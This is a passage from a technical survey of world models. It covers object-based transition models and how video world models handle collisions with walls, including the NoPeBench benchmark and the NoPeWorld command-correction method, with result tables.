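Exploration can get an agent to distant places sooner, but the actions it tries depend on what it is rewarded for. If it is rewarded for finding places where an ensemble of networks disagrees, and every network has learned to predict x + a, it has little reason to push against the wall. Once it hits the wall by chance, the networks may start to disagree there, giving it a reason to return. A bonus for actions it hasn't tried recently, as in Dyna-Q+, doesn't depend on the networks' predictions and would make the agent try the push anyway.

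The planner's own attempts are probably the most efficient source of data for correcting a false shortcut, because the agent tries moves that would affect its plans. Chen and colleagues' passive agents recovered with small amounts of data, which supports this, but those agents used learned policies, and the study did not compare how much data each source needs to produce a collision. The goals also have to vary, or the agent will learn about the walls on its usual routes and leave the others untested. The agent still has to explore somewhat to find doors that the model wrongly predicts are closed.

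## Models that represent solid objects and collisions

If the corridor model received the distance d to the wall ahead as well as the agent's position, the true rule would become

x′ = x + min(a, d)

which is the same at every wall. Object-based transition models try to learn rules of this kind from images. They predict how an object will move from the action and from the other objects around it.

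### An early object-based model

Zhu, Huang and Zhang (2018), in *Object-Oriented Dynamics Predictor*, trained a neural network to do this without telling it what the objects were. It makes a prediction in four steps:

1. The network assigns each pixel to an object or a class of objects. All walls share one mask, which marks the pixels that belong to walls. Each moving object has its own mask.
2. It cuts out a window around the moving object, 33 pixels wide in an 80-pixel image. The window shows where nearby things are relative to the object, but not where the object is in the level.
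3. For each mask in the window, a separate small network outputs a movement for every possible action. The model adds these movements to the one that the action would cause by itself.
4. The model shifts the object's pixels by the total and draws them over the background.

Suppose pressing right normally moves the agent by 1. A wall directly to its right can contribute −1, so the total is zero and the agent stays put. Because the window moves with the agent, the small network produces the same output beside a wall that was not in its training data.

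Zhu and colleagues tested this on *Monster Kong*, a platform game in which walls stop the agent, ladders let it climb, and it falls through empty space. They trained the model on data from an agent pressing random buttons in one to five layouts. They then tested it on ten new layouts and compared it with two earlier networks that predict images without modelling how objects affect each other. The table shows how often each model predicted the agent's position exactly.

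| Training layouts | Object-based model | AC Model | CDNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 1% | 33% |
| 2 | 78% | 17% | 18% |
| 3 | 86% | 22% | 20% |
| 4 | 90% | 44% | 25% |
| 5 | 95% | 70% | 19% |

The AC Model was right 99% of the time on the layouts it had trained on, so it had mostly memorised them. After training on one layout, the object-based model was exactly right only 22% of the time, but 82% of its predictions were within two pixels. It scored between 88% and 94% when the new layouts contained objects that looked somewhat different. On photographs of Mars, where steep slopes stop a rover, it was exactly right 70% of the time, compared with 46% for CDNA and 10% for the AC Model.

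These figures combine steps into walls with all other movement. Still, a model that ignored walls could hardly reach 95% in a game where a random agent keeps getting stuck against them.

### Newer object-based models

Newer systems keep the idea but represent objects differently. *ObjectZero*, the agent in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), uses a pretrained network to turn an image into a set of codes, roughly one per object. A second network passes information between the codes and predicts how they will change, as well as the rewards and values used for planning.

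*SCOUT* (2026) makes the question of whether something moves explicit. For each object i, it predicts a displacement Δμ, a number m that is 1 if the object moves and 0 if it doesn't, and a number v that is 1 if the predicted change is physically valid. The new position is

μ′ = μ + m · Δμ

An ordinary network has to learn an abrupt change in its output at a wall. This model can instead set m to 0, which leaves the object exactly where it was. The formula doesn't use v, so a planner would have to check v separately to reject an impossible move.

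*RoleWorld* (2026) transfers rules between environments by giving objects roles. An object can have several roles, and the rules attached to each role stay fixed in the new environment. The agent must work out which objects have which roles, and it runs tests when the answer could change its decision. If one role were "blocks movement", an agent facing an unfamiliar barrier might push it once to see whether the role applied. The method considers only changes that its existing library of rules can express, so the library would already need to include such a role.

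### What these models still need to have seen

An object-based model also needs examples of collisions. In the careful corridor data, the agent never gets closer than 0.2 to the wall, so x + a and x + min(a, d) fit equally well. The 2018 model would have a further problem with such data, because it learns to separate walls from open floor by their different effects on the agent, and those effects don't differ in the data if the agent never touches a wall.

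Zhu and colleagues' random agent produced many blocked moves. The researchers also balanced the training images between those that changed after an action and those that didn't. *ORD-WM* (2026), a model of rigid objects, supplements its standard robot demonstrations with 1,000 recordings of objects being pushed, so its training set includes deliberately collected examples of contact.

The training examples don't have to include every wall. A few layouts can be enough if the new walls look and behave like the old ones. A glass door or a curtain could still mislead the model, because the glass may look like open space and the curtain like a wall. A model can also generalize to new layouts without separate object masks. Sobal and colleagues' PLDM, which plans with a single code for the whole image, coped with new mazes after training on five layouts.

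### Driving video models into walls

Video world models usually have no list of objects. They generate video in chunks of roughly a second, given the earlier frames and a command such as "walk forward". Most recent ones are diffusion models built on a large network called a diffusion transformer.

Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Non-penetrating World Models*, measured how often such models allow movement through solid objects. Existing tests seldom checked this. Dai and colleagues found that only 13 of the 158 navigation cases in WBench direct movement into a visible obstacle, and WorldMark removes blocked routes.

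The NoPeBench benchmark has 100 routes in 32 simulated scenes, and each route leads into a wall or another solid object. The model first receives frames from the simulator, Unreal Engine, that end between half a second and three seconds before contact. It then generates five seconds of video while the command to move forward continues, sometimes combined with a sideways movement. The simulator runs the same command with collisions switched on, which stops the camera on 35 routes and slides it along the obstacle on the other 65.

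A video counts as a violation if the camera enters an obstacle, passes through it between two frames, or makes it disappear. To check, the researchers reconstruct the camera's path from the video and place it on the simulator's true map. They count a violation only if it exceeds the likely measurement error. This procedure was right on 366 of 391 simulator videos with known outcomes.

Five of the six models produced violations on 77% to 95% of the routes. The sixth, WorldPlay2, produced them on only 11%, but it often avoided them by not following the command, and it backed away on 36% of routes.

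Dai and colleagues suggest that training videos rarely or never show a command blocked by a wall, which would make such a command out-of-distribution. They didn't test this, but it is plausible, especially for the five models with high violation rates, which all take camera positions as commands. If the command attached to a training video is the path the camera took, the command and the movement always agree, so even a video of someone bumping into a wall would be labelled as a command to stop. WorldPlay2 takes keystrokes instead, and a recording can show someone holding down a key while stuck. This might help explain its lower violation rate, though it differs from the other models in other ways too.

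### How NoPeWorld changes the command

NoPeWorld, Dai and colleagues' remedy, leaves the video model unchanged and corrects the command before the model carries it out. It borrows two rules from computer graphics. The first is to check the whole path of a movement, because its end may lie in free space beyond a thin wall.

The second rule says what should happen on contact. If u is the commanded movement and n is a direction of length 1 pointing straight out of the wall, the movement becomes

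u − min(0, u·n) n

This removes the part of u that points into the wall and keeps the rest. Someone who tries to move 0.6 m into a wall and 0.8 m along it slides only the 0.8 m, and someone who walks straight at the wall stops.

A game engine can apply these rules because it stores the shape of every obstacle. A video model doesn't store these shapes, so NoPeWorld trains a small network, called a head, to estimate the results of applying the rules from the video model's hidden states, which are the numbers its layers pass to one another. The head has fewer than two million parameters, while the video models have billions.

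For training, the researchers ran 729 simulator videos from 44 other scenes through each video model. At each decision, they considered 34 possible movements: the command itself, a stop, four shortened versions of the command, and 28 turns to either side. The simulator's map gave two labels for each one:

- **Clearance g:** the smallest gap between the obstacles and a disc of radius 0.25 m that follows the movement. A movement is safe if the gap is at least 0.05 m.
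- **Closeness to the command:** exp(−2ε²), where ε measures how far the movement is from what the game engine would do, relative to the length of the command.

The simulator can work out that a movement would hit the wall even if the camera in the video never made it, so the labels give the head examples of collisions that the recordings lack. The head's safety target changes smoothly from 0 to 1 over a few centimetres of clearance, so the network doesn't have to learn an abrupt jump.

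When someone uses the video model, the head scores all 34 movements before each chunk. NoPeWorld discards those whose estimated probability of being safe is below a threshold, between 0.80 and 0.95 depending on the model. It keeps the original command if that command wasn't discarded and no other remaining movement has a clearly better closeness score. Otherwise it chooses the remaining movement with the highest closeness score, or stops if none remain.

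In prediction mode, the head reads the hidden states from the previous chunk. In collision mode, it reads the hidden states after the first step of generating the new chunk, and the video model repeats that step if the command changes.

The same trick would work for rule A in the corridor. From 4.5, the largest step that doesn't cross the wall is 0.5. If a step of 0.5 replaces the full step, rule A correctly predicts 5. Rule A is still wrong about the full step, but it is never applied to it.

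### Violations and lost movement

Across the six models, the average violation rate fell from 74% to 16% in collision mode. Dai and colleagues also tried two simpler remedies. One added a sentence to the text prompt with the obstacle's name, its distance, and an instruction for the camera to stop or slide. The other used a separate network to estimate depth from the generated images and stopped the camera if the next movement looked unsafe.

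Each table cell shows the percentage of routes with a violation, followed by the Safe-Intent Score out of 100. A video scores zero if it has a violation or goes against the command, and it loses points for stopping too early or failing to slide.

| Video model | No remedy | Text prompt | Depth estimator | NoPeWorld, collision | NoPeWorld, prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-World 2.0 | 89 / 5 | 94 / 4 | 2 / 34 | 7 / 50 | 4 / 56 |
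| HY-WorldPlay | 86 / 5 | 83 / 8 | 0 / 38 | 15 / 38 | 21 / 43 |
| Echo-WM | 86 / 11 | 86 / 12 | 2 / 14 | 3 / 44 | 5 / 42 |
| Evoke-Turbo | 77 / 8 | 80 / 10 | 4 / 11 | 30 / 27 | – |
| WorldPlay2 | 11 / 36 | 9 / 43 | 1 / 31 | 1 / 25 | 4 / 29 |
| Hy-Nomas | 95 / 2 | 95 / 5 | 50 / 20 | 40 / 31 | 45 / 29 |

The text prompt had almost no effect on the five models that take camera positions, even though it gave them accurate information about the obstacle that NoPeWorld never received. The depth estimator prevented violations best, with an average violation rate of about 10%. On LingBot-World 2.0, it allowed violations on only 2% of routes, but the camera made 2% of the sliding movement that the game engine produced. NoPeWorld made 19% of that movement in collision mode and 30% in prediction mode.

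However, the depth estimator could only stop the camera, while NoPeWorld could choose among 34 movements, so the difference in their scores may partly reflect the movements available to each. Losing the whole slide multiplies a route's score by about 0.14, so a method that stopped perfectly at every obstacle would score about 44. The depth estimator's score of 34 on LingBot-World 2.0 is fairly close to that limit. A depth estimator that could also choose a slide might do much better, but Dai and colleagues didn't compare NoPeWorld with one.

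On the 35 routes where stopping is correct, the depth estimator's measurements show the camera reaching the obstacle 43% of the time on LingBot-World 2.0 and 83% of the time on NoPeWorld in collision mode. These percentages exaggerate the difference, because the camera counts as having arrived only if it comes within about 0.6 m, and the median closest distances, 0.68 m and 0.54 m, fall on either side of that threshold.

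NoPeWorld has a clearer advantage in speed. LingBot-World 2.0 took 53.7 seconds to generate a route. Prediction mode added 0.7 seconds, collision mode 9.9, and the depth estimator 14.7. On WorldPlay2, NoPeWorld prevented most of the remaining violations but lowered the overall score, because the model already slid along many obstacles.

### False alarms and misses

In a separate test, Dai and colleagues gave the head real simulator frames, so errors in the generated video couldn't affect its decisions. It let through 0.6% to 11.5% of unsafe commands, depending on the video model and the mode. In collision mode on LingBot-World 2.0, it let through 2.6% of unsafe commands and changed 7.0% of safe ones. It changed safe commands much more often on some other models, reaching 30% on HY-WorldPlay in prediction mode and 49% on Hy-Nomas in collision mode.

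Many of these alarms had little effect. On 50 further routes with nothing in the way, collision mode changed at least one Hy-Nomas command 92% of the time, but the camera still covered 98% of the commanded distance. Across all models and both modes, the camera stopped early or turned back on at most 8% of the open routes.

The heads also reduced violations outside the simulator. Dai and colleagues used 131 other starting images, including views from behind a character and scenes with moving people or vehicles, and had two AI models check the videos for violations. On LingBot-World 2.0, the violation rate fell from 67% to 19% around fixed obstacles, and from 18% to 8% with moving obstacles in collision mode. These rates are less certain than those from the true map. Compared with human labels, the first judge found 91% of the violations, and 78% of the videos it flagged had real violations.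 For the second judge, the figures were 81% and 92%.

The 100 main routes leave out glass, thin poles and moving bodies, and their commands were chosen in advance. A planner would be a harder test because a search over many plans is likely to find some of the unsafe commands that the head misses.

### Why the hidden states matter

The head's success shows that the hidden states contain information about obstacles. On LingBot-World 2.0, it separated unsafe commands from safe ones with an AUROC of about 0.96 for the chunk about to begin. Predicting one chunk ahead, or 0.75 seconds, it scored about 0.83. Two chunks ahead, it scored between 0.64 and 0.67, no better than a guess based on timing alone.

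The researchers then trained the same kind of head on other inputs. The AUROC was 0.58 for the pixels of the previous chunk and 0.85 for the compressed images that the video model works on, compared with 0.97 for hidden states. The head trained on hidden states also chose better movements, roughly halving the shortfall from the best available choice compared with always keeping the command. The heads trained on pixels and compressed images brought almost no improvement.

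Dai and colleagues conclude that the model knows where its walls are but doesn't act on it. A more cautious reading is that the distance to a surface is easy to extract from the hidden states. Any model that draws a convincing approach to a wall needs something like this, because the bricks have to grow at the right rate as the camera gets closer, and ordinary videos contain many examples of that. The pixels also contain the distance, since the depth estimator can recover it from them, but a small head can't.

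A model can represent where a wall is without having learned what happens when a command leads into it. The head learned what happens from labels based on the simulator's collision rules. The finding therefore rules out the explanation that these models predict movement through walls because they have no information about them. Missing data could still be the cause if the models' training data lacked examples linking a visible wall to a blocked command. NoPeWorld's training labels supply that link.

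The way the models receive commands is another possible cause. A model trained to put the camera wherever the command specifies may do so even when the image shows a wall there. To separate the two explanations, someone could train one copy of a video model on blocked commands and another on the same amount of ordinary video. If only the first copy learned to stop, that would be good evidence that missing examples were the main problem. NoPeWorld can't show which explanation is right because it never changes the video model's weights.

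The head can also flag wall crossings in the corridor that ensemble disagreement would miss, because the wall is visible in the video model's input and the head has learned from other scenes that walls block movement.

### What happens at and after contact

A model can avoid passing through objects and still get collisions wrong. *WMEVAL* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared six video world models with the Unity game engine in nine scenes, giving both the same actions wherever a model's controls allowed it. Its tests measure the consequences of contact but don't count how often something passes through an object.

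In generated videos of a billiards scene, estimates of the balls' momentum and energy had an average error of 26.8% for Project Genie and 23.3% for Matrix-Game 2.0. The measurement error, found by applying the same method to the game engine's own video, was 4.9%. Collisions may not be the main reason for the models' errors, because Project Genie had a similar error of 25.7% when driving a car, where the measurement error was 5.5%.

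Another scene shows how errors build up over several contacts. A ball rolls into a structure and should start a chain of events that ends with a row of dominoes falling. Project Genie's videos showed the complete chain in 3 of 15 attempts, and the game engine's in 13 of 15. The engine scored below 15 because the AI judge that assessed the videos sometimes failed to recognise a correct chain. When the judge answered questions about single events, Project Genie's videos scored 90%, so most events looked right even though the full sequence usually failed.

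In *WorldPhy*, Chu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did measure penetration, but in a different setting. For each of 300 tasks, they gave 13 video models a picture of a robot and a written instruction, such as to pick something up. A separate model judged whether robot arms, objects or surfaces passed through one another. The share of videos without such errors ranged from 15% for CogVideoX1.5-5B to 99% for Kling 3.0, and several other models scored above 90%.

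These high scores are consistent with the NoPeBench results. A written instruction doesn't specify exactly how the robot moves, so the model can generate a familiar movement that avoids the obstacle. In NoPeBench, the model receives a command to move forward and keeps receiving it after the way is blocked. In the corridor example, a written instruction is like a request for a video of someone walking, while a NoPeBench command is like a request for the result of a full step right from 4.5.

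The judge in WorldPhy agreed with human ratings of penetration only 79% of the time on a test set balanced between good and bad videos, so small differences between the best models mean little. All 13 models scored lowest on whether objects moved only when something touched them and whether objects fell, rested and collided plausibly. Even Kling 3.0 scored only about 85% on each, so its videos more often showed an object moving without being touched than one passing through another.
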